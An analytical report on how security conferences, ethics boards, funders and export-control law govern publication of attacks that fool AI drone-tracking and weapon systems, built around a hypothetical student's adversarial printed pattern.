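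An online code repository could restrict access by asking users to prove who they are and say why they want the material, as companies that make synthetic genes already do. Those companies sell mostly to laboratories with an address and a reputation. An ambulance service could pass such a check, but a bus driver in Kherson might be afraid to join a list of people trying to evade Russian drones, in case the list leaked. A weapon maker could apply through a university or a company with a harmless name to hide its identity.

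Righetti and Boulanin also want someone, perhaps a committee of the IEEE's robotics society, to record real cases in which people misuse robotics research. This record could replace some guesses in the student's example, such as how many groups can rebuild an attack from a description. For attacks on weapons, it would also need to include cases in which a published attack protected someone.

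## How do conferences and journals decide on such papers?

The doctoral student can choose to publish her printed sheet, but other people decide where it appears. Computer scientists publish much of their research at conferences, where a program committee of fellow researchers judges each paper's ethics and quality. The four leading security conferences are USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, ACM CCS and NDSS. FlyTrap and the DroneID decoder appeared at NDSS, and Banshee appeared at the IEEE symposium.

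*Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, CCS, November 2026) examines how the four conferences handle ethics. It draws on 99 calls for papers, in which conferences announce their rules, 37 review forms, and interviews with ten senior and ten junior researchers. People who agree to talk about ethics for an hour probably care about it more than most, so the interviews are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how common each opinion is.

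### How a flagged paper reaches a decision

Three of the four conferences have a research ethics committee, a group of reviewers who examine papers that raise ethical concerns. A paper usually goes through these steps:

1. **Flag.** A reviewer notes an ethical concern on the review form.
2. **Question.** One or two members of the ethics committee read the paper and put questions to the authors through the submission website.
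3. **Recommend.** The ethics committee advises the program chairs, who run the conference. It cannot reject a paper itself.
4. **Decide.** The chairs accept or reject the paper. Occasionally they publish it with a statement about its ethics.

CCS has no central ethics committee, and leaves these cases to the chairs of its subject tracks.

A paper that no reviewer flags never reaches the ethics committee. Some of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees worried that reviewers who concentrate on the technical work overlook ethical problems. One said the worst cases come from authors who "don't realize that ethics is applicable". In 24 separate interviews by Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Computer Security Research*, one researcher said that a reviewer can determine only whether a team addressed the ethical issues in its paper, not whether it behaved ethically.

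Outsiders learn little about the review from a paper's acceptance. NDSS accepted FlyTrap, which mentions armed drones when it describes who might use the umbrella, but not in its ethics section. A reviewer may have asked about weapons and received a good answer in private, or nobody may have noticed the omission.

One interviewee suggested that ethics committees also read a random sample of papers that nobody flagged. This might help only a little, as in the following example with invented numbers. If three reviewers read the student's paper, and each independently has a 30 per cent chance of noticing that it matters for weapons, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.7³ = 66 per cent. If the committee also reads one in ten of the unflagged papers, the figure rises to 69 per cent. If instead a question about weapons on the review form doubled each reviewer's chance of noticing, the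 figure would rise to 94 per cent.

Researchers often complain that ethics committees see a study only after it is finished, when any harm to participants has already happened. This matters less for the student, because most of the harm her work could do would come from publication. But the committee may still be too late, because both USENIX and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy let authors post a preprint, a public version of the paper, while reviewers are still reading it.

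### How the rules developed

In the 2000s, program committees were small enough to discuss every submission in one room, and ethical worries came up there informally. Many were about botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. Researchers disagreed about whether it was ethical to infiltrate a botnet to study it.

That debate led to the Menlo Report of 2012, which adapted the principles of medical research ethics to computing. Its four principles are respect for persons, which includes informed consent and protecting vulnerable people; beneficence, which means weighing harms against benefits; justice, which means sharing the burdens and benefits fairly; and respect for law and the public interest. According to Hantke and colleagues, none of the four conferences mentioned the report in a call for papers until 2022. Sri Ramulu and colleagues point out that the US Department of Homeland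 Security has since archived it without replacing it.

When Hantke and colleagues asked why conferences had become more concerned with ethics, nine of the 20 interviewees mentioned the paper known as "Hypocrite Commits", more than any other case. Researchers at the University of Minnesota had sent deliberately flawed changes to the developers of the Linux operating system, without asking for their consent, to see whether such flaws could get into the code. During peer review, somebody advised the researchers to consult their institutional review board, which decided that the study did not involve human subjects. The IEEE symposium accepted the paper for 2021, but the researchers withdrew it after the Linux developers and other researchers objected.

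The IEEE symposium and USENIX Security both set up ethics committees in 2022, and NDSS now has one too. The committees grew out of a case in which researchers mistreated the people they were studying, although one senior researcher told Hantke and colleagues that the case was only "a catalyst", since people in many fields were becoming more sensitive to ethical questions. If a paper on autonomous weapons does harm, the harm will probably come after publication instead, from strangers who read it.

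USENIX Security has changed its rules most often.

| Symposium | Ethics | Artefacts |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | One sentence in the call for papers | |
| 2022 | First ethics committee, with 15 experienced reviewers | |
| 2025 | Every paper must discuss ethics | New policy on sharing |
| 2026 | Every paper must include an appendix that considers everyone affected | Due with the paper |
| 2027 | Appendix recommended | Due three days after the paper |

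In the first round of submissions for 2025, the organisers rejected more than 20 per cent of papers, mainly because they had no ethics section. Many authors had not known about the rule. One program chair told Hantke and colleagues that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it", but more than half of the interviewees said that writing such sections made them think about their research. Others gave the sections little thought. Two junior researchers admitted copying text from other papers or having a language model write the section.

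Before the rule, most papers did not discuss ethics. Sri Ramulu and colleagues found no such discussion in 839 of the 1,154 papers that the four conferences published in 2024. Most of those 839 were theoretical papers or designs for better systems, so the omission is often reasonable. Of the 116 papers that involved human subjects, 102 discussed ethics. Across all the papers, 257 mentioned telling manufacturers about flaws, and only 159 weighed harms against benefits. So security researchers were used to writing about the people they had studied and the companies they had warned, but not about people outside both groups, such as someone under an armed drone.

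USENIX dropped the requirement for 2027. Its *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) explains that the organisers expect most papers to need little ethical analysis and want to save the effort for research with new or substantial risks. Reviewers will still judge the ethics of every paper and may ask for more information. An attack that could disable weapons clearly carries such risks, but researchers who tested it only on a consumer drone may not recognise this.

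### Listing everyone a paper affects

For its 2026 symposium, USENIX asked authors for a stakeholder analysis of at most one page. Authors list the people and organisations that the research or its publication might affect, and describe the possible effects on each, now and in the future. They then explain what they have done to reduce the harm and what harm remains. Finally, they justify doing the research and, separately, publishing it. Authors may use another method if they can defend it.

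Davis, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers*, offer a list of typical stakeholders to start from. Applied to the student's first print, which hides a van, their categories might give this:

| Who | Category | How publication could affect them |
|---|---|---|
| The drone's maker | Private institution | Learns of the flaw and can repair it |
| The army that flies the drone | System operator | Misses some targets until the repair |
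| Ambulance crews | Vulnerable population | Can hide, at least for a while |
| A militia moving rockets | Adversary | Can hide its trucks |
| People in other cars nearby | Broader public | The drone may find them instead |
| Residents within range of the rockets | Broader public | More rockets may reach them |

Adversary is the hardest category to apply. Davis and colleagues use it for people who might misuse published results to attack a system or get past its controls. An ambulance crew that puts the sheet on its roof is getting past a weapon's controls, so an author who filled in the list mechanically could count the crew as adversaries.

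The list also does not show how to weigh one row against another. USENIX suggests weighing harms against benefits, or focusing on people's rights, and asks authors to explain their choice when the two methods disagree. Its examples of research with both good and bad uses include tools for finding software flaws, studies of why people fall for fraudulent emails, and systems that make internet users anonymous, but not weapons.

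Anonymity systems are the closest comparison to the student's sheet. They protect people from repressive governments and also hide criminals. USENIX adds that using one can itself endanger a person if the authorities notice. The sheet could also put people in danger, because soldiers who learned to recognise the pattern might stop or shoot at any van that carried it, including vans that no drone would have attacked.

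### Why reviewers disagree

Reviewers who agree on all the facts can still reach opposite conclusions. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (Kohno, Acar and Loh, 2023) uses a set of dilemmas to show why. In one, researchers find a flaw in a wireless medical implant whose manufacturer has gone out of business, so nobody can repair the device. The scenario assumes that no attacker will ever use the flaw. Patients have a right to know about it, but some might have the implant removed out of needless fear and lose its medical benefits.

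A reviewer who judges by outcomes would keep the flaw secret, while one who judges by rights would tell the patients. Kohno and colleagues report that committee members sometimes argue from these two frameworks without realising it. Naming them helps people see what they are arguing about, though it does not settle the argument.

The dilemma gets harder if the device is a weapon. Suppose an automatic gun protects a town from incoming drones but has a flaw that nobody can repair. The residents have a right to know that their protection is unreliable, but an enemy will certainly read the announcement too. A reviewer who looks at outcomes therefore has a much stronger reason to keep quiet than in the case of the implant, so the two reviewers disagree more, although neither has changed their principles.

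Another of the dilemmas, about confidentiality, arises when a committee member receives a paper that reveals something unknown about a product made by their employer. If the student's reviewer worked for the drone's maker, keeping the secret would leave the employer's weapon vulnerable, while passing it on would let the maker start retraining before any ambulance crew had seen the sheet. USENIX requires reviewers to keep submissions confidential. Its conflict-of-interest rules cover reviewers who have worked with the authors or belong to an organisation that funds them, but do not mention reviewers whose employer makes the product under attack. The student could ask the chairs to exclude such a reviewer, but they may refuse if they think the student is trying to avoid a competitor.

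Nationality and politics can also matter. One researcher told Sri Ramulu and colleagues that some reviewers consider it unethical to attack an American company's firewall but acceptable to breach China's Great Firewall, yet insist that ethics is clear-cut. Another said a reviewer criticised their study after wrongly assuming that students at their university shared rooms, as many do in the United States. A committee might likewise be more comfortable with an attack on Russia's V2U than with one on the American-made Hornet, even if both papers were equally dangerous to bystanders. Reviewers may have good reasons to treat the two drones differently, since one belongs to an invader, but they should state those reasons openly.

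USENIX Security added philosophers to its ethics committee in 2025 and paired them with technical members. People who knew of the arrangement told Hantke and colleagues that it worked well. Interviewees' support for bringing in outside experts averaged 4.6 out of 5. For a paper on weapons, a committee would probably also need someone who knows the law of war, and someone who has worked near a front and can say whether an ambulance crew would use a printed sheet.

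### When the rules require the attack itself

Conferences also want authors to share their artefacts so that others can check the results. Such a rule could force the student to release the file used to print her pattern.

For 2026, USENIX expected authors to make their artefacts available when they submitted the paper. It allowed exceptions if authors explained the omission, including one for keeping attack methods from people who might use them before defences are in place. But on a short companion page, *Ethics and open science policy*, USENIX threatens to reject any paper whose artefacts are not shared publicly and permanently, and mentions no exceptions. An author who read only that page might release a dangerous file for fear of having the paper rejected.

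The exception also fits weapons badly, because it assumes that the attack becomes safe to publish once somebody has built a defence. If the weapon's maker repaired the drone, the student would lose her reason for withholding the file just when the file stopped protecting anyone. If the maker never repaired the drone, she could withhold the file forever, even though ambulance crews could still use it.

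The 2026 rules also meant that if authors gave reviewers an artefact at submission, it had to stay public for USENIX to accept the paper. The student therefore had to publish her pattern or ask the reviewers to judge her claims without it.

USENIX has largely solved this problem for 2027. Authors may keep artefacts private because of "adversarial risk", and the rule does not mention defences. USENIX still asks them to show the material to reviewers if possible, and only the reviewers assigned to the paper have access. Those reviewers could run the student's pattern against the tracking model, compare it with a sheet of random colours, and confirm her figures without making the file public, but they could not confirm that the pattern works on a real weapon unless they had access to one.

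The IEEE symposium strongly encourages authors to provide artefacts but does not require it. Banshee, whose authors withheld their control software, appeared there.

### What a committee can do with a paper it objects to

Rejection is the strongest measure a conference has. Researchers interviewed by Hantke and colleagues generally thought it essential, but only as a last resort after the authors have had a chance to respond. Rejected papers often appear anyway. One interviewee had seen a leading conference reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it.

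The unilateralist's curse applies to conferences as well as research teams. Suppose each of the four conferences has an 80 per cent chance of rejecting a harmful paper, independently of the others. If the paper goes to one after another until it is accepted, the chance that one of them accepts it is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59 per cent. Most interviewees liked the idea of a joint ethics board for all four conferences but doubted that anyone could organise it. A joint board could also wrongly reject a useful paper, which would then have no other leading conference to go to.

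Two interviewees were not worried about papers that move to lesser venues, because such papers have "basically no impact" and do little for a researcher's career. That may discourage unethical research, but a pattern that hides a truck from a drone works equally well whether it was published at a famous conference or on a personal website.

A conference can also publish a paper with a warning. Hantke and colleagues cite two examples. The 2015 paper on Encore described a way to measure internet censorship that could make people's browsers contact forbidden sites without their knowledge. The other, from NDSS 2021, showed how websites can track visitors through the small icons that browsers store. Some interviewees thought that these warnings make the committee's reasoning public and discourage imitation. Others said that a paper with a warning is still published, and that the preprint usually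 lacks the warning. A warning would help even less with a paper on weapons, because the people most likely to misuse it would not care what the committee thought.

Neither paper concerned weapons. If a committee had rejected or cut a paper on attacking weapons, the public would probably not know, because reviewers must keep submissions confidential. The published record is therefore poor evidence of how committees treat such papers. The acceptance of FlyTrap and Banshee shows that committees will publish attacks on consumer drones, but not whether they would publish an attack tested on a military one. Hantke and colleagues support publishing anonymized versions of ethics committees' rejection decisions. For weapons papers, these would have to be vague enough not to reveal the attack.

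The researchers interviewed by Sri Ramulu and colleagues disagreed about whether to publish unethical research that has already been done. Some would reject it to avoid setting a precedent, while others thought the field could learn from it. But they agreed that a paper should not be published if publication itself causes the harm. That principle applies more directly to attacks on weapons than anything in the "Hypocrite Commits" affair. But withholding the student's sheet may also lead to deaths, so the committee would still have to compare the harms.

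A compromise is to accept the paper once dangerous details are removed, but conferences leave little time for this. For 2027, authors in USENIX's first round submit in late August, have one week in November to answer the reviewers, and learn the result on 3 December. They then have 12 days to make any changes the committee requires. The IEEE symposium does not accept papers conditionally. Instead, it publishes a short review with every accepted paper, giving the committee's reasons for accepting it and any remaining concerns, and the authors may add a reply. By contrast, the journals that received the two bird flu papers in 2011 were able to wait several months for advice.

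Conferences can delay publication, however. USENIX lets authors ask it to hold back an accepted paper until the symposium opens. For a paper from the first round of 2027, the wait is almost seven months, from mid-January to 11 August. The student could use that time to get her sheet to an ambulance service. She would also have to hold back the talk, the preprint and the press release until August.

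Sometimes the committee does not make the final decision. Kohno and colleagues recall that a lawsuit prevented the publication of a paper at USENIX Security in 2013, and that the paper did not appear until 2015.

### A separate assessment of misuse

The IEEE symposium already asks researchers who submit new kinds of attack to discuss in detail whether and how others could use them for harm. It also expects them to tell the maker about a flaw before the period for answering reviewers ends, and considers longer delays only in exceptional situations. A student who does not want a weapon repaired would have to persuade the chairs that her case is exceptional.

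Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, want conferences and journals to go further and require a structured assessment of dual use next to the description of methods. They were writing about AI agents that break into computers, and took the idea from the life sciences, where researchers increasingly assess how others might misuse dangerous work. The assessment would cover four subjects, which the student could answer roughly as follows:

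- **Whether the work helps defenders more than attackers.** As with Failure-First's scores, the answer depends on whom she counts as a defender.
- **Safeguards.** She can withhold the file, but a printed sheet cannot check who is using it.
- **Whether a release can be reversed.** Once other people have copied the file, she cannot get it back.
- **How easily people can use it.** Anyone with a large printer can.

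The last three answers all count against the sheet. A committee that added up the answers without settling the first question would probably reject the attacks that civilians could use most easily and accept complicated ones that only armies could use.

Happe and colleagues see the assessment as a way to make authors responsible for thinking about misuse before they submit. Experience with ethics sections suggests that some authors would copy the answers from other papers. NeurIPS required statements on wider effects in 2020 and has since given authors a checklist. Several people Hantke and colleagues interviewed would like security conferences to do the same. A checklist takes less time to fill in, and its questions can be specific. For attacks on drones and robots, the questions could cover whether armed machines use the same component, what the machine does after the attack succeeds, and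 who is likely to be nearby.

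## What do ethics boards, funders and the law control?

Conference reviewers see the doctoral student's paper only after she has finished the work. Her university, her funder and the state can step in earlier. Each controls part of what she does, but hardly any of them is both responsible for considering whom her printed sheet would help and able to stop her from publishing it.

### What an IRB looks at

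Xie and colleagues explain that the videos and survey in the FlyTrap study needed no full review. IRB officers confirmed that the videos were not human-subjects research, because the researchers had obscured the faces in them and nobody could be identified. The survey was exempt because it collected no identifying information and put nobody at risk. These decisions concerned the people filmed and surveyed, and did not cover armed drones.

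An ethics board would have little basis for considering armed drones. US federal rules define a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains data by interacting with them, or whose identifiable private information the researcher obtains. This wording dates from 1981, according to a National Academies volume on the rules. The researcher obtains no data about people in the path of an autonomous weapon, so the definition doesn't cover them.

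Under US federal regulations, as published in the eCFR, an IRB should weigh the risks to subjects against the importance of the knowledge a study produces, but should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying that knowledge. The board therefore counts the value of a discovery in the study's favour but doesn't count the harm that strangers might later do with it. One practical reason is that a board could never finish forecasting every use of every result. The people in a study are also much easier to protect, because the researcher knows who they are and can ask for their consent.

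*The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, by SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department, recommends that boards also try to reduce the risks to people whom a study endangers although they are not its subjects. It acknowledges critics' worry about "mission creep" but does not accept this as a reason to ignore such people. A board that followed the advice might ask who will be walking under the student's test flights. It probably still would not ask about a driver who dies a year later because somebody in another country printed her pattern, since that death would be a long-range effect of applying the knowledge.

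### German committees that ask about misuse

Germany has committees that advise on questions such as whether to publish these attacks. In 2014 its main research funder, the DFG, and its national academy of sciences, the Leopoldina, called on research institutions to review work that others could misuse. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert (2024), in *Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation*, counted at least 122 committees that do so, advising more than 300 institutions. They review "security-relevant" research, meaning its results could be misused to harm people's lives, health, freedom, property or environment, or peaceful coexistence. Such research is "of concern" if the misuse could follow directly and the damage could be considerable.

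The *Leitfaden für die Arbeit der Kommissionen für Ethik sicherheitsrelevanter Forschung*, the Joint Committee of DFG and Leopoldina's 2026 guide for these committees, defines misuse as direct if it needs no significant further step, judged by the skills, equipment and time that step would take. A file that anyone can print would probably meet this test, but a description of the student's method might not, because most militias would struggle to turn it into a working sheet.

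The guide's questions suit her case better than most checklists that security researchers have proposed. One is whether the work raises the risk at all, or whether comparable information is already public, which is the idea of added help. Another is what harm might follow if nobody did the research, and the guide gives ongoing military conflicts as an example. To answer that question properly, a committee would have to include the harm to ambulance crews who would go without the sheet.

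Under the guide's model statutes, a committee has at least five members, including a lawyer and somebody from ethics, philosophy or theology. The chair makes a first assessment within two weeks, and a full review should take at most four more weeks. The committee can open a case itself if it hears of a risky project. It may recommend that researchers publish later, shorten or leave out sensitive results, or share them only on request, after weighing what other researchers lose when they cannot reproduce the work. It should recommend complete silence only in special cases, and the guide sets no "red lines" by design.

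The committee's vote does not bind the student, who could publish the file the next day. The university's leadership would receive a copy of the vote, however, and might have its own opinion. The vote can also matter to publishers and funders, which increasingly ask for one.

These committees see few cases. In four surveys covering 2016 to 2023, institutions reported at least 124 cases, about one per committee over eight years. Nine received entirely negative advice. The true number of cases is higher, since only about half the contact persons answered the latest survey. That survey, for 2022 and 2023, recorded at least 30 projects, including six from engineering and two from computer science. The committees cleared seven without conditions and eleven with conditions, and advised against two altogether.

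None of the cases that Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert describe from those two years is an attack on a drone or a weapon, although many respondents gave no details. Their closest illustrative example is AI that finds security flaws in routers and phones so that people can repair them, which could also help criminals. So it is hard to know how a committee would treat the student's sheet. She might also never ask one, since the contact persons, on average, put their committee's visibility within their own institution below 50 per cent.

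ATHENE, Germany's national centre for applied cybersecurity, has adapted the scheme to a field where nearly every project is about attacks. Its *Research and Knowledge Security* (2026) classifies projects by what they produce, not by their topic. Open, publishable defensive research is not sensitive. Attack tools that work against systems in the field are, and the institution's leadership decides on such projects, with an advisory board available for ethical questions. FlyTrap's finished patterns, which worked on drones already on sale, would presumably have counted as sensitive. Even for sensitive projects, restricting publication is a last resort and must have a time limit.

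### What funders can ask for

The US National Science Foundation and NASA funded FlyTrap. Much of what such agencies fund is fundamental research, whose results researchers are free to publish. A defence contract may instead require the sponsor's approval before anyone outside sees the results. This gives the sponsor a power over the paper that an IRB and a German committee lack.

Military money does not always come with that condition. The US Army Research Laboratory's camouflage studies, for example, are public. The terms depend on the contract, so a researcher should read it before starting, when she can still turn the money down.

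An army with the right to approve the student's paper could delay it while repairing its own drones, or keep the sheet for its own trucks. Either way, the ambulance service would probably learn about the sheet last.

The German committees have already dealt with funding of this kind. One advised against an energy project because it considered the project a clear case of arms cooperation. In an engineering project, the funder's terms made the work look like contract research, so the committee recommended consulting the institution's board and the responsible federal ministry. In a biology project, a committee was uneasy about who had commissioned the work, and it set special conditions on confidentiality and publication.

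ATHENE asks much less of the researchers it funds. They must apply its procedure or an equivalent one and confirm this on request. ATHENE can withhold its funding or its name from a project, but it can't forbid the work.

Universities can also turn down military work on principle. After the Second World War, many German institutions adopted "civil clauses" in their charters, committing themselves to peaceful and civilian research. According to Science4Peace Forum's *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025), recent world events have led people to question these clauses. The peace research institute PRIF reports that Bavaria became the first German state to ban them in 2024, and that the country has argued about them since.

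Civil clauses are poorly suited to attacks on weapons because they concern the purpose of the research. The student's work would probably be civilian if she made her sheet to hide ambulances, but probably not if she made the same sheet to hide an army's supply trucks. Once published, the sheet would have the same effect in either case. The clause would affect whose money she could take, and perhaps how she could describe her work, but it would not protect anyone from the effects of publication.

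### When a file counts as an export

Export-control law can restrict knowledge as well as equipment. Under EU Regulation 2021/821, which covers goods and technology with both civilian and military uses, a researcher needs a licence to email controlled software or technical details abroad, or to read a controlled document over the telephone to someone abroad. Breaking the rules is an offence whatever her motives, and BAFA, the German licensing authority, warns that academic freedom is not a "Freifahrtschein" (free pass).

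Export controls have two main exemptions for science. One covers basic scientific research, and ATHENE describes it as narrow. An attack tested on a particular drone is applied work, so the student would have to rely on the other, which covers information in the public domain. Neither helps if a sponsor has restricted publication or the recipient is under sanctions. "Catch-all" rules can also require a licence for items that aren't on any control list.

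It is unclear whether the law controls her sheet. The law mostly covers information that helps people make or use a sensitive product, whereas the sheet stops a product from working. But explaining why a tracking model fails also reveals something about how it works, and an army might regard a pattern designed to defeat targeting software as military equipment in its own right.

| What the student does | Likely position under EU rules if the file is controlled |
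|---|---|
| Puts the file online for everyone | Exempt once public, but she may need permission to make it public |
| Emails the unpublished file to an ambulance service in Ukraine | Probably needs a licence |
| Publishes the paper, keeps the file back and sends it to a foreign laboratory on request | Probably needs a licence |
| Lets a sponsor decide whether she may publish | Loses the exemptions for research |
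| Reports the flaw to a drone maker under sanctions | Sanctions may forbid it |

The law therefore restricts the cautious options most. A researcher who releases everything can at least argue that the information is in the public domain. One who holds back the dangerous part, or gives it first to the people the weapon threatens, is sharing unpublished technical details with selected foreigners, which export control exists to regulate. The last row affects coordinated disclosure, because a German student who found a flaw in Russia's V2U could break the law by telling its maker, even if she thought a safer V2U would kill fewer civilians.

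A researcher should ask her university's export-control office before she emails anyone. Every German institution in ATHENE has such an office. Export control came up in 16 of the German committees in 2022 and 2023.

In the United States, the Export Administration Regulations cover products with both civilian and military uses. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover weapons and technical data about them, such as the information needed to design, build, operate or repair one. Work on a consumer drone would normally fall under the first set of rules, if either. A researcher who took apart a captured weapon, or worked from its manual, could easily come under the second.

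American export rules can apply even when nothing leaves the country. Giving a foreign colleague in a US laboratory access to controlled technology can count as a "deemed export". Fundamental research is excluded, which is why many American universities are reluctant to let sponsors veto publications. But the exclusion protects information better than objects, so sending a foreign laboratory the drone or circuit board used in an experiment may still be restricted.

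ATHENE warns German researchers that software and equipment made in the United States can stay subject to US rules after they reach Europe. Scaleout's targeting software, for example, ran on an American computer board. ATHENE treats the US rules as a practical risk to consider, because they do not by themselves create a duty under German law.

The student most needs to know whether she may make controlled information public without asking, and neither system makes this clear. Once a paper is in every library, the information in it is plainly in the public domain, but that may not excuse the person who put it there. A researcher who has tested an attack only on a commercial drone and an open model can probably publish it without trouble. This is much less certain if the attack was tested on a real weapon.

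### When somebody sues

A company can go to court to stop a paper. The lawsuit over the 2013 USENIX Security paper delayed it by two years. In the student's case, even a 90-day delay would give the weapon's maker time to make the sheet almost useless.

The maker would need legal grounds to sue. It would have a stronger case if the researcher had used stolen software or broken a confidentiality agreement, but the student used an open model and a drone from a shop, which makes the case much weaker. A lawsuit would also publicize that the drone has a weakness worth going to court over. Armies might find that useful, while an ambulance service would learn only that an attack exists.

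### The 2024 warning about open research

In 2024, researchers at Harvard and MIT warned that autonomous weapons could lead governments to restrict AI research (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*). They reasoned that such weapons depend on AI experts, data and advanced chips, which a few countries have dominated, and that those countries will want to keep their lead. The paper predicts export restrictions, official oversight and redaction of publications, less international collaboration, and monitoring of researchers. It also warns that public anger at autonomous weapons could lead to limits on AI research in general.

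Since 2021, Canada has required applicants to certain research programmes to state whether their field has both civilian and military uses. In 2023, the European Commission listed ten sensitive technologies, including AI, sensors, and robotics and autonomous systems. In 2024, Canada announced that it would stop funding sensitive research with partners tied to foreign military or security bodies that could threaten its national security. Its first lists named institutions only in China, Russia and Iran. The same year, Danish universities began background checks on visiting scientists from those three countries, and the EU adopted recommendations on research security, which include closer contact between researchers and state bodies such as intelligence services.

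These measures support the prediction about collaboration better than the one about censorship. They mostly govern whom a researcher may work with and who pays, and none requires her to submit a paper for approval. FlyTrap, Banshee and CHAI all appeared after the warning and describe in detail how to fool drones. China's ban on publishing unrepaired software flaws without official coordination is closer to what Simmons-Edler and colleagues feared, but it dates from 2021 and grew out of computer security. However, papers that a government quietly stopped would leave little trace, so researchers may be less free to publish than the public record suggests.

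Less collaboration could still make published attacks less reliable. If laboratories in rival countries can't share trackers, drones and test results, fewer teams could check one another's attacks, as one team did with the road signs.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues would regulate military data sets and research explicitly about autonomous weapons, but not basic AI research. They also want universities to declare how much military work they accept and to supervise military-funded projects more closely. Under the proposed regulations, the student could publish what she learned from a consumer drone. If she then tested the sheet on a real autonomous weapon, the result might be restricted, even though an ambulance service would need that result most.
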